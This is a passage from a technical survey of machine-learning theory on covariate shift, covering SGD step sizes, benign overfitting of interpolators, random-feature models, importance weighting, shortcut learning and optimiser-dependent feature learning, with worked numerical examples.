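Correlations in the target cause a different problem. Liu and colleagues also consider a target whose inputs all lie along a single line that cuts across the source directions. Here ν = 1, and the gaps that SGD leaves along different directions can add up instead of counting separately, so it helps to learn more directions. For a = 2, s = 1 and r = 0, the best number of directions to learn is n^(1/2), compared with n^(1/3) when the target keeps the source directions uncorrelated. As n grows, the step size should stay roughly constant for the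 single-line target and shrink as n^(−1/3) for the uncorrelated one. With a million examples, the two step sizes differ by a factor of about 100, and using either one on the other target raises the error about tenfold. SGD is also optimal over a narrower range for the single-line target, which for a = 2 is s ≥ 1 for plain SGD and s > 2/3 with momentum.

Unlabelled target inputs contain information about ν, but source data do not. However, a developer with enough target inputs to estimate T could compute the best preconditioner directly. Wu and colleagues leave open how SGD itself could use unlabelled data.

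Their own comparison of source and target data has the same weakness. They give each run the step size that minimises its target risk, so the "m² rule" describes what pretraining can achieve with ideal tuning. Similarly, the best amount of regularisation in Fan and colleagues' theorems depends on how fast the target's variances decay and how smooth the true function is relative to the target.

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, analyses a predictor that needs less tuning. It averages the labels of nearby training examples and varies the number of neighbours from place to place. The user must know how smooth the true relation is, but nothing about the source and target distributions. Yet its error rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors over broad classes of distribution pairs, though these exclude Gaussian inputs. The predictor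 learns slowly when the inputs have many dimensions. With ten dimensions and a relation that changes at most in proportion to distance, the guaranteed error falls as n^(−1/6) even without shift, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much data.

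## What overparameterisation adds

Most of the results so far concern a single pass of SGD. An overparameterised linear model can instead keep training until it reaches the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits all the labels exactly, including their noise. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that practitioners repeatedly report that larger networks do better under shift. These reports are surprising because fitting the noise might be expected to make a model do badly on new data and even worse on a shifted target.

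### How weak directions absorb label noise

Fitting noise does little harm when a few strong directions carry the signal and a very large number of weak directions share the remaining source variance. Let k be the number of strong directions and Λ the total variance of the weak ones.

The weak part of each training input then has a squared length of about Λ, and the weak parts of different inputs are almost perpendicular. To fit a noisy label exactly, the model can add a small multiple of the corresponding input's weak part to its weights. This hardly changes its predictions for the other training examples or for new inputs, whose weak parts are also almost perpendicular to all the training ones.

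The interpolator behaves along the strong directions like ridge regression with a penalty of μ = Λ/n, even without an explicit penalty. Here Λ is the total variance of the weak directions and n is the number of examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001. Then Λ is 10 and μ is 0.01, so the strong weights shrink by about 1%.

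Label noise gives the weight along weak direction i a variance of about nλ_iσ²/Λ². Multiplying this by λ_i and adding up over the weak directions gives an error of σ²n/R_k, where

R_k = Λ² / (sum of λ_i² over the weak directions)

R_k measures how many weak directions share the noise. It equals their number if they all have the same variance, and it is close to 1 if one of them dominates. The strong directions add kσ²/n, as in classical regression, so the whole noise error is about

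σ²(k/n + n/R_k)

This section leaves out constants and the factor ½. In the example, the noise error is 0.02σ², half of it from the weak directions.

Overfitting is benign if k is far below n, R_k is far above n, and Λ is small compared with n times the largest variance. Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that the interpolator's source error can vanish only under conditions like these.

### Shifts along strong and weak directions

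Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, extend this analysis to a shifted target. They assume that S and T share eigenvectors and that the inputs vary independently along them, without heavy tails. If the target multiplies the variance along every strong direction by α and along every weak direction by β, the noise error becomes

σ²(α × k/n + β × n/R_k)

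(This α has nothing to do with the fourth-moment constant in the earlier bounds.) For k = 10, n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the formula gives:

| Target | R_k = 100,000 | R_k = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.02 | 0.0101 |
| Weak variances ten times as large (β = 10) | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Strong variances ten times as large (α = 10) | 0.11 | 0.1001 |

Spreading the noise over more weak directions almost cancels the effect of a shift along them, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a shift along the strong ones. In general, the noise error stays small as long as α is well below n/k and β is well below R_k/n. In the example, the limit on α is 100 in both columns, while the limit on β rises from 100 to 10,000.

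The comparison assumes that Λ stays at 10, so each of the ten million directions has a variance of 0.000001. If the added directions each had a variance of 0.0001, like the original ones, Λ would rise to 1,000 and μ to 1, and the strong weights would shrink by half. Extra weak directions therefore help only if they add little total variance.

Replacing the step size γ with 1/Λ in Wu and colleagues' bound for one-pass SGD gives Mallinar and colleagues' formula. In the bound, a learned direction contributes t_i/(nλ_i) to the noise error and an unlearned one contributes nγ²λ_it_i, apart from logarithms. With the same replacement, the threshold for learning a direction, 1/(γn), becomes Λ/n, which is the implicit ridge penalty. So for label noise, fitting the data exactly with the help of many weak directions is like making a single pass with a small step size.

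For signal, however, Mallinar and colleagues prove that the bias error is at least of the order of the sum of t_i(w_i*)² over the weak directions, on average over the signs of the weights. The interpolator leaves these weights close to zero. If w* has a weight of 1 along a weak direction where the target variance is 1, the error is about 1, whether there are a hundred thousand weak directions or ten million. This is the same failure as in the earlier example with swapped variances.

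In their simulations the bias was negligible, so they classify shifts by noise error alone. They call a shift beneficial if the model does better on the target than on the source, and malignant if it does worse. When the variances in the strong and weak directions change in opposite ways, the outcome depends on which change has the larger effect. They call overparameterisation mild if the weak directions' term dominates and severe if the strong directions' term does.

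| Strong variances | Weak variances | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Smaller | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| Larger | Larger | Malignant | Malignant |
| Larger | Smaller | Beneficial | Malignant |
| Smaller | Larger | Malignant | Beneficial |

The total variance of the target is therefore a poor guide to the model's error on it. One simulation used 500 examples, with 70 strong directions of variance 1 and 4,830 weak ones of variance 0.005. In the target, the strong directions had 12.5% more variance and the weak ones 35% less, so the total variance rose slightly, from 94.2 to 94.4. The formula predicts that the noise error falls from 0.24σ² to 0.22σ², and in the simulation the model did better on the target than on the source. With both changes reversed, the total variance was slightly lower and the model did worse.

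Another simulation had 60 examples and 10 strong directions. The shift doubled the variance in the strong directions and cut it to a tenth in the weak ones. As the researchers added weak directions, the shift changed from beneficial to malignant. According to the formula, the crossover is at 324 weak directions.

The theorem's upper and lower bounds agree only up to constant factors, so they determine the sign of the effect only when one term is much larger than the other. In the simulation with 500 examples, the two terms differ by a factor of about two, which is too little for the theorem to determine the sign, so the evidence for that case is the simulation.

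### Blurred and noisy photographs

Mallinar and colleagues also tested the classification on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used only the dog and truck images, represented each by its 3,072 pixel values, and fitted the minimum-norm interpolator to between 500 and 2,000 images. This setting breaks two assumptions of the theorem, since S and T do not share eigenvectors and no linear rule generates the labels.

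Two results agree with the theory. Blurring removes fine detail and so reduces the variances, and the model was more accurate on blurred test pictures than on the originals. Random pixel noise mainly adds variance along weak directions, and it made the model less accurate.

Applying both filters to the same picture lowers the strong variances and raises the weak ones. This combination improved accuracy under severe overparameterisation and reduced it under mild overparameterisation, again as predicted. (The paper's text calls the runs with 500 pictures mild and those with 2,000 severe. By its own definition, it should be the other way round, because n/R_k falls and k/n rises as n gets smaller.)

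### Adding features without adding inputs

In linear regression, the number of weights equals the number of input dimensions, so a theorem about one is also about the other. Random feature models let the two vary independently. They pass the input through a layer of N units with fixed random weights and train only the weights that combine the units' outputs.

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, calculate the error of these models in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions p, examples n and features N tend to infinity with their ratios fixed. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The function's weight vector w* is equally likely to point in any direction. In this limit, the model can learn only linear functions, even though its units are nonlinear. The formulas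 agree well with simulations with 512 input dimensions.

With more features than examples and no ridge penalty, their result has a simple form:

error = A + B × n/(N − n)

A and B depend on S, T, the label noise and the ratio p/n, but not on N. So once N exceeds n, adding features never increases the error on the source or the target. Just above N = n the second term is very large, which produces the double descent peak. A developer who enlarges a small model may therefore see its error rise before it falls.

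The source error and the target error each have their own A and B. Since both depend on N only through n/(N − n), plotting one against the other for models of different sizes gives an exactly straight line with slope B_target/B_source. Suppose, for example, that A is 0.10 and B is 0.20 on the source, and that both are 0.30 on the target:

| Features | Source error | Target error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
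| N = 2n | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| N = 11n | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Most of the benefit comes early, and two thirds of the original gap remains however large the model gets.

B grows with the variance of the inputs, and variance along weak source directions increases it most. Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift hard if the target's total variance is no smaller than the source's and the ratio t_i/λ_i is larger for weaker source directions. In this report's terms, a hard shift has poor overlap. If the total variances are equal, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. A hard shift also increases the bias, and increases the total error as long as the label noise is not too large.

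For many pairs of distributions, neither is harder by this definition, because it requires the ratio to change in the same direction across the whole spectrum. For such pairs, model size or activation function can determine which target has the larger error.

In the limit of very many features, and when the total variances are equal, the best ridge penalty is the same for every target, so a developer can choose it with source data alone. This depends on w* having no preferred direction, which excludes the earlier example in which SGD had to learn 20 useless directions to reach a useful one. With fewer features, a penalty tuned on the source can be wrong for the target. Under hard shifts, the target error can then rise with model size over some range, even with the best penalty for the source at each size.

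### Accuracy on the line

Tripuraneni and colleagues present the straight line as an explanation for a pattern in image classification. They cite Recht and colleagues, who compared many classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected to resemble it. A classifier that was one percentage point more accurate than another on CIFAR-10 tended to be 1.7 points more accurate on CIFAR-10.1. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found linear trends for a wide range of networks and datasets.

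The slopes agree with the theory in at least one comparison. Tripuraneni and colleagues plotted published results for two altered versions of the ImageNet test set. The slope was above 1 for greyscale pictures, which are harder, and below 1 for the pictures that human annotators had labelled most consistently.

The theorem covers much less than the empirical pattern, though. It applies to the squared error of models that differ only in their number of random features, while the empirical studies measure the accuracy of classifiers that also differ in architecture and training. For models with fewer features than examples, the theoretical relation is far from linear, but a small ridge penalty keeps it close to linear.

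The trend also has exceptions in practice. Some of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' pretrained models were far above it on sketches. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the fine-tuning distribution but less accurate on most shifted ones. Liang and colleagues reported a nonlinear relation between accuracy on different subpopulations in *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023). Source accuracy is therefore a useful guide to target accuracy mainly when the models being compared were trained in similar ways.

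The regression theory gives a reason to expect such exceptions, because different training methods can leave errors along different directions. Both errors move together when only the number of random features changes, but they may not when the algorithm or its starting point changes.

### When ridge regression stays benign

Mallinar and colleagues require S and T to share eigenvectors. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drops this requirement and allows any target with finite variances. Its results cover ridge regression with any penalty, including zero, which gives the minimum-norm interpolator.

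They find that the source must spread its weak variance over many directions so that those directions can absorb the noise harmlessly. The target can concentrate its weak variance in far fewer directions, as long as the total is no larger than the source's.

In the example with 100,000 weak source directions of variance 0.0001, the target could have 100 times this variance along 1,000 of them and none along the rest, which would leave the total unchanged. The noise error from the weak directions would remain 0.01σ². If all the signal lay along the strong directions, the bound on the bias would roughly double. A rule based on the largest ratio t_i/λ_i would instead allow for a hundredfold increase.

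Tang and colleagues simulated a source with 10 strong directions and n² weak ones with variance n^(−1.5). They increased their measure of shift along either group to 5, 25 and 100. Larger shifts gave larger errors, but the interpolator's error fell roughly as 1/n in every case.

Ridge regression does much worse when the target varies strongly along the source's weak directions. In Tang and colleagues' counterexample, the source has k directions with variance 1 and about √n directions with variance of order 1/√n. The target has variance 1 along all of them, and w* is zero along the weak ones. The error is at least of order 1/√n for any penalty. The construction has fewer weights than examples, so it does not show that overparameterisation itself causes harm.

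The same penalty that reduces noise along the weak directions also shrinks the strong weights. Suppose n = 10,000, k = 10, σ² = 1 and w* has length 1, with 100 weak directions of variance 0.01. Without a penalty, noise along the weak directions adds about 1 to the target error. A penalty of μ = 0.1 reduces this to 0.008, but it also shrinks the strong weights by 9%, which adds another 0.008. The total error would be higher with a larger penalty, because of the extra shrinkage, or with a smaller one, because of the extra noise.

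Principal component regression avoids this conflict. It uses some of the inputs to estimate the k strongest source directions, then runs ordinary regression along those directions only. It sets the weights along all other directions to zero, so the target's variance along weak directions hardly affects the error. If it uses half of the 10,000 examples to estimate the directions, label noise adds about 0.002 to the error. Small mistakes in the estimated directions add an error of order 1/n.

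Tang and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this analysis. The error of ridge regression with the best penalty they tried fell as n^(−0.48), while the error of principal component regression fell as n^(−0.99).

One-pass SGD should also do well here, because it separates strong from weak directions more sharply than ridge regression does. With a constant step size of 0.0004, γn is 4, and SGD closes 98% of the gap along the strong directions. The earlier formulas for one-pass SGD give a target error of roughly 0.004, about a quarter of ridge regression's. Tuning the step size on the source would give nearly the same value.

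All this depends on the signal lying along the strong directions, because principal component regression sets the weights along the weak directions to zero and SGD with a small step size leaves them close to zero. Principal component regression also requires the user to choose k, the number of components to keep, and it needs a clear gap between the strong and weak variances to estimate the strong directions accurately.

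### Larger models and ensembles

Hao and colleagues study a case in which overfitting does not remain benign on the target, whereas the results so far describe conditions under which it does. Their model also has N random features, and it uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The target adds a random disturbance to each input, independent of the input, and they measure the error for the worst disturbance of a permitted size.

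The permitted disturbances are large. Along strong directions, the ratio of added variance to source variance may grow with the sample size n, up to an average of order n/k. At that ratio, the term α × k/n in Mallinar and colleagues' formula stops shrinking. As n grows, the source error tends to zero, but the worst target error stays above a positive constant.

The lower bound on this target error is proportional to

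σ²τ × (p/N + share of the source variance in the weak directions)

where τ measures the size of the disturbance and p is again the number of input dimensions. More features reduce the first term only. Going from N = p to N = 10p cuts it from 1 to 0.1, while the second term stays the same. The upper bound contains further terms that do not depend on N, including one for how steeply the true function changes with its input.

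Averaging the predictions of several models with independent random features has a similar effect. Hao and colleagues guarantee a relative improvement proportional to 1 − 1/K for K models, so two models get half of the possible benefit and ten get 90%. The guaranteed improvement also shrinks with p/N, so an ensemble of already very wide models gains almost nothing.

Simulations with 40 examples and 40 input dimensions showed the same pattern. Wider models and ensembles had lower target error, and the advantage of ensembles disappeared as the models became very wide. But the theorem requires the input dimension p to be at least n⁴, or about 2.6 million for 40 examples. The simulations therefore suggest that the effect holds beyond the theorem's conditions, but they don't test the theorem.

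Hao and colleagues also compared variances across real image collections, using a pretrained network to extract features from photographs, clip art, sketches, infographics and quick drawings. The variances in the other collections, including several of the largest, differed considerably from those in photographs. If natural shifts mostly affect strong directions, the protection from extra weak directions is of limited use. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because it matches variances by rank, and the strongest direction in sketches may differ from the strongest one in photographs.

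The benefit also depends on the disturbance being unrelated to the input. An attacker who knows the model can choose a disturbance that lines up with the noise the model has memorised. Hao and Zhang showed in separate work that benignly overfitted models are overly sensitive to such attacks, and that greater overparameterisation makes them more vulnerable.

### Input dimension and network width

Mallinar and colleagues tested whether a network becomes more robust with every parameter added, as the theorems might seem to imply. They took networks with three hidden layers of either 512 or 2,048 units and trained them on 200 noisy examples until the training error was almost zero. The inputs had either 2,000 dimensions or 20.

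With 2,000 dimensions, the networks responded to shifts as the linear theory predicts. With 20, they did worse on both kinds of target than on the source, though the shift that should have been beneficial did less damage than the malignant one. Widening the hidden layers made no difference in either case, although it added many parameters.

A larger experiment gave the same result. The researchers trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11.7 million parameters, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. The network has over 200 times as many parameters as there are pictures, but there are far more pictures than the 3,072 pixel values in each one. Blurring the test pictures reduced accuracy, whereas it had improved it for the linear model trained on at most 2,000 pictures.

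These theorems therefore don't show that adding parameters is enough to help. In the linear results, the weak directions of the inputs absorb the noise, and a wider hidden layer doesn't add such directions to the data. Tripuraneni and colleagues and Hao and colleagues do prove that extra random features help, but only for high-dimensional inputs. The number of input dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples in the first proof, and much faster in the second. Mallinar and colleagues note that practical deep learning usually has many parameters but fewer input dimensions than examples.

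The training algorithm also matters. Gradient descent favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights, but developers often train large networks with other optimisers, such as Adam. In some settings, Adam favours solutions whose largest weight is as small as possible. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that this kind of interpolator can also overfit benignly when there is no distribution shift, but under a stricter condition on the weak variances.

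With 1,000 examples and 100,000 equally weak input coordinates, the condition for the gradient-descent solution requires each coordinate's variance to be far below 0.01, while the condition for the other solution requires it to be far below 0.0000001. A variance of 0.0001, as in the example above, meets only the first condition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails the second may still predict well.

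For interpolators that minimise the sum of absolute weights, even the full covariance matrix S does not determine whether overfitting is benign. Barzilai and Shamir construct a problem in which each input coordinate takes only two values, and the interpolator's excess risk is at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. Overfitting is benign if the inputs are instead Gaussian with the same covariance matrix.

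## When the features learned first do not carry over

The argument for transfer assumes that one predictor is best on both source and target. This assumption can fail when the model cannot represent the true relation between input and label. Even when a shared best predictor exists, SGD may first learn a feature that predicts the label only in the source.

### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose again that y = x² for every input, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a line. The line that best fits the source data is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.006. At x = 2.5, this line predicts about 2.33, while the true value is 6.25.

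On target inputs spread evenly between 2 and 3, the line x − 1/6 has a mean squared error of about 17.3. The best line for the target is 5x − 37/6, and its error is again 1/180. Each distribution has a line that fits it well, but no single line fits both well. More source data only brings the model closer to x − 1/6.

Adding x² as another input makes the model correct, and enough source data will then remove the error on the target. Reaching a given error there takes far more data than on the source, though. With label noise of variance σ², a least-squares fit to n examples has an error from noise of about 3σ²/n on the source and 2,810σ²/n at x = 2.5.

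The source data may also fail to determine the relation, even when the model can represent it. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions. Such a network can follow x² closely up to x = 1 and then continue in a straight line with a slope of about 2, giving about 4 at x = 2.5, where x² is 6.25. This function still fits the source data, which contain no examples beyond x = 1. Liu and colleagues appeal to the expressiveness of overparameterised models, which does not solve this problem.

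Transfer can also fail when the model is nearly correct. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers models that can approximate the true relation well everywhere. Least squares may still choose a different predictor that is accurate on the source but much worse on the target. In the worst case, the density ratio between target and source multiplies the approximation error.

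### Weighting the source examples

Importance weighting multiplies each source example's loss by the ratio of target density to source density at its input, so that the weighted average over the source equals the average over the target. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proves that, with plenty of data, these weights are best when the model is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the true relation between inputs and outputs. Equal weights are best when the model is correctly specified.

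Suppose the target inputs in the example are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The density ratio is 2 in this range and 0 below it, so weighting discards half of the source data. The fitted line becomes 1.5x − 0.54, and the misspecification error on the target falls from 0.0056 to 0.00035. But the noise error doubles, from about 2σ²/n to 4σ²/n. If σ² = 1, weighting helps only with more than about 380 examples.

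For moderate amounts of data, Shimodaira recommends weights between the two extremes. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes one version, which raises the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best amount of correction depends on the size of the shift, the noise, the degree of misspecification and how accurately the user can estimate the density ratio. No weighting can help with targets between 2 and 3, because the source contains no inputs there.

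A correct model needs no weights because the true parameters give the highest expected log-likelihood at every input, so they are also best on average under any distribution of inputs (Tian 2024, *Lecture 3*). Weighting does not change what the estimator converges to, but it can make the estimate noisier.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turn this into a guarantee for limited data. They prove that, for linear regression, ordinary maximum likelihood on n source examples has a target error of order tr(TS⁻¹)/n and that no method can do better, both up to a logarithmic factor. The trace is the sum of the ratios t_i/λ_i, which equals the effective dimension D in Wu and colleagues' bound once SGD has learned every direction. With ten Gaussian inputs of variance 1, moving the target's mean by a distance of 10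 raises the trace from 10 to 110. Unlike importance weighting, maximum likelihood does not need a bounded density ratio.

The guarantee holds only above a minimum number of examples, here about 1,000 before constants and logarithms, so it doesn't cover overparameterised models. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong predictor while the weighted version converges to the right one. Their proof that weighting is minimax optimal covers only a specially constructed problem.

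### When the relation itself changes

If the output depends on the input differently in the target, even a correct model with unlimited source data will make errors. Let w_s and w* again be the best predictors on source and target. Mallinar and colleagues show that the target excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator then includes the term

(w* − w_s)ᵀT(w* − w_s)

(without the factor ½). The term does not depend on n or the training algorithm. Importance weighting cannot remove it either, because reweighting the source examples does not change their labels, which follow the wrong rule for the target. In the spam example, a new user who disagrees with the others about what counts as spam has to label some messages.

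Learning the source well can even be worse than learning nothing. Suppose a direction with target variance 1 has a weight of 1 in w_s and −1 in w*. A model that leaves the weight at zero has an error of 1 along this direction, while one that has learned the source perfectly has an error of 4. A partly trained model can therefore do better than a fully trained one, because its weight is still closer to the target's −1.

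### A shortcut beside a reliable feature

A shortcut feature can do similar damage even when the relation between the full input and the label stays the same. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a data model with 300 inputs. The label y is 1 or −1, and the second input always equals y. The first input is 10z, where z equals y in 90% of source examples and 10% of target examples, and −y in the rest. The other 298 inputs are noise with variance 1. A weight of 1 on the second input and 0 on all others therefore predicts y perfectly on both distributions.

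The strongest source direction lies almost exactly along the first input and has a variance of 100.6, while most of w* lies along a direction with a variance of only 0.36. With squared loss and a step size of 1/1,200, about the largest that Zou and colleagues' condition for Gaussian inputs would allow, one-pass SGD closes 99% of the average gap along the strong direction in 53 steps. The average model then predicts roughly 0.8z. Its mean squared error is about 0.35 on the source and 2.8 on the target, where always predicting zero would give 1. The second input has more influence on the prediction than the first only after nearly 2,000 steps.

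For regression, this harm is temporary. The labels contain no noise and there are more examples (1,000) than weights (300), so the only exact fit uses the second input alone, and repeated passes over the data lead to it.

Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss instead, and with that loss the harm can last. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 source examples for 50,000 passes. It classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the target examples. Accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on the rest.

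The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, and their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. This classifier is the smallest weight vector w for which the margin, y wᵀx, is at least 1 on every training example. Using only the second input, the reliable feature, takes a weight of 1. The first input, the shortcut, gives the same margin with a weight of 0.1, which adds only 0.01 to the squared length of w, except on the examples where the shortcut is wrong. The classifier can memorise these exceptions from their noise inputs. Raising the margin of one exception from −1 to 1 adds only about 4/298 = 0.013 to the squared length. If exceptions are rare, the shortcut plus memorisation therefore takes much smaller weights than the reliable feature.

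Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions. The result also holds with fewer weights than examples, so it does not require overparameterisation. The constants are unspecified, and the experiment may not meet the theorem's conditions because it has about 100 exceptions and only 300 inputs.

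As a remedy, they propose losses that push all margins towards the same value. In their data model, a linear classifier with equal margins on all training examples must rely on the second input alone if there are more examples than weights. These losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

### How larger models memorise exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that larger models can rely more on shortcuts. They grouped the examples by label and shortcut, with blond men as one group, and gave each group equal total weight in training. This is importance weighting for a target in which the groups are equally common. They then measured the error on the group where the model did worst.

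| Data | Best small model | Models that fit all training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut) | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds (type of bird, with background as the shortcut) | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell as model size increased in both cases. Putting extra weight on the exceptions forces a small model to use the reliable feature, because it cannot memorise them. A large model can fit every example, and once it has, the loss is close to zero however the examples are weighted. Among the solutions that fit every example, training favours those that memorise fewer, so it favours a shortcut that works for most of the data and leaves only the exceptions to memorise.

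In simulations with 3,000 examples, 90% of which followed the shortcut, worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for very large ones. With groups of equal size, larger models did better. Discarding most of the majority examples also helped. A large model trained this way on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

This setting differs from Tripuraneni and colleagues' regression problem, where adding features to an overparameterised model never increased the target error. In that problem, w* had no preferred direction and no shortcut competed with it. When there is a shortcut, source error is a poor guide to target error, because some dependence on the spurious feature can improve source performance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between this dependence and test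 loss on the source distribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' CelebA experiment showed that pretraining alone does not solve the problem.

### Simplicity bias

In a linear model, a feature's variance determines how fast SGD learns it. Neural networks also construct their own features, and SGD tends to construct simple ones first. Researchers call this simplicity bias and have often used it to explain why networks predict well on new data.

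Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. In one of their datasets, a single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes with 95% accuracy. Along each of the other coordinates, the two classes alternate in seven bands, so separating them takes six pieces but gives 100% accuracy. Networks trained on these data reached only about 95%, and randomizing all the banded coordinates did not affect their accuracy. The same networks learned the bands perfectly when the simple coordinate was absent.

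In another dataset, each image had a handwritten 0 above a picture of a car or a 1 above a picture of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them classified the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle pictures alone. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered inputs, made the networks use the complex features.

These results come from standard training on datasets built to separate the two kinds of feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the digits and vehicles again and finds networks that do rely on the vehicles, using the leading components from a spectral analysis of networks.

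The amount of training data also affects whether a model relies on a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to compressing the labels into a two-part message that describes a rule and then its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time, so that recording its mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example. If a perfect but complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it gives a shorter message only when there are more than about 21,000 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 124,000 examples, and if it never fails in the source data, no amount of that data is enough. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

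### A shortcut that delays learning XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how a nonlinear network comes to rely on a shortcut. Each input has d coordinates equal to 1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, which is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third coordinate is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a fraction q of the source examples. The other coordinates are random.

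All coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so S gives none of them an advantage. The third coordinate's advantage is that it predicts the label on its own, whereas the first two do so only in combination. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects this kind of advantage to the linear theory. A sufficiently wide network can behave like a linear model with a fixed, very large set of features. Shortcuts correspond to directions of high variance among those features, so training learns them first. The paper also shows that shortcuts can dominate even when the loss controls the margins, so the max-margin explanation is incomplete.

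LaBonte and Muthukumar's network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step. The theorem requires q to be much smaller than 1/log d, a wide network, small initial weights and large batches. After about as many steps as SGD would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, accuracy is close to 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and close to zero on the exceptions. On a target where the third coordinate is random, the network would do no better than guessing.

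Training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on the third coordinate takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. In the second, the shortcut grows exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but they start smaller by a factor of about √d. In the last and longest phase, the network already classifies most examples confidently, so their gradients are small and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

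If q stays fixed as d grows, the exceptions eventually stop the shortcut from growing, and XOR can catch up. In a simplified model of a single hidden unit, the XOR weight grows from then on at a rate of 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q). Compared with q = 10%, catching up from an initial XOR weight of 0.001 takes nearly five times as long when q is 1% and about 31 times as long when q is 0.1%.

Simulations with 100 coordinates broadly agree. With q = 0.1, the shortcut dominated throughout the run that LaBonte and Muthukumar show. With larger shares of exceptions, several units began to learn XOR around step 500 while others kept the shortcut, and the network could eventually classify both groups correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary because they have no proof for the full network.

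### Adam and SGD learn different features

The optimiser also affects which features a network learns. Adam, which developers commonly use for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. In Adam's simplest form, sign descent, every parameter moves by the same amount at each step, and the gradient sets only the direction. Parameters with small gradients therefore change faster than they would under SGD.

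In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyse a problem with two relevant coordinates. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster. They prove that gradient descent with very small steps turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, which produces a straight boundary. Sign descent also produces diagonal units and a bent boundary, which has a lower error under further conditions on the clusters. The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified linear loss. In simulations with finite data and the usual loss, Adam's accuracy was higher by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

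The differences were much larger on data with shortcuts:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, colours swapped in the target | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digits above vehicles, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same after retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Synthetic true-or-false inputs with a simple shortcut | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In the second test, the digit agreed with the label in 95% of the training pictures, and Adam still failed badly on the exceptions. The third row shows that both networks had learned much more about the vehicles than their predictions showed, since a new last layer was enough to recover that information. Vasudeva and colleagues note that simple features can be better when source and target are the same, and they do not recommend Adam for every purpose.

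Later work found cases where the ranking reverses. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on digits with one extra pixel that signalled the label. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, but as the pixel became brighter, it harmed SGD more than it harmed Adam or Muon, a newer optimiser that balances the strong and weak components of each update.

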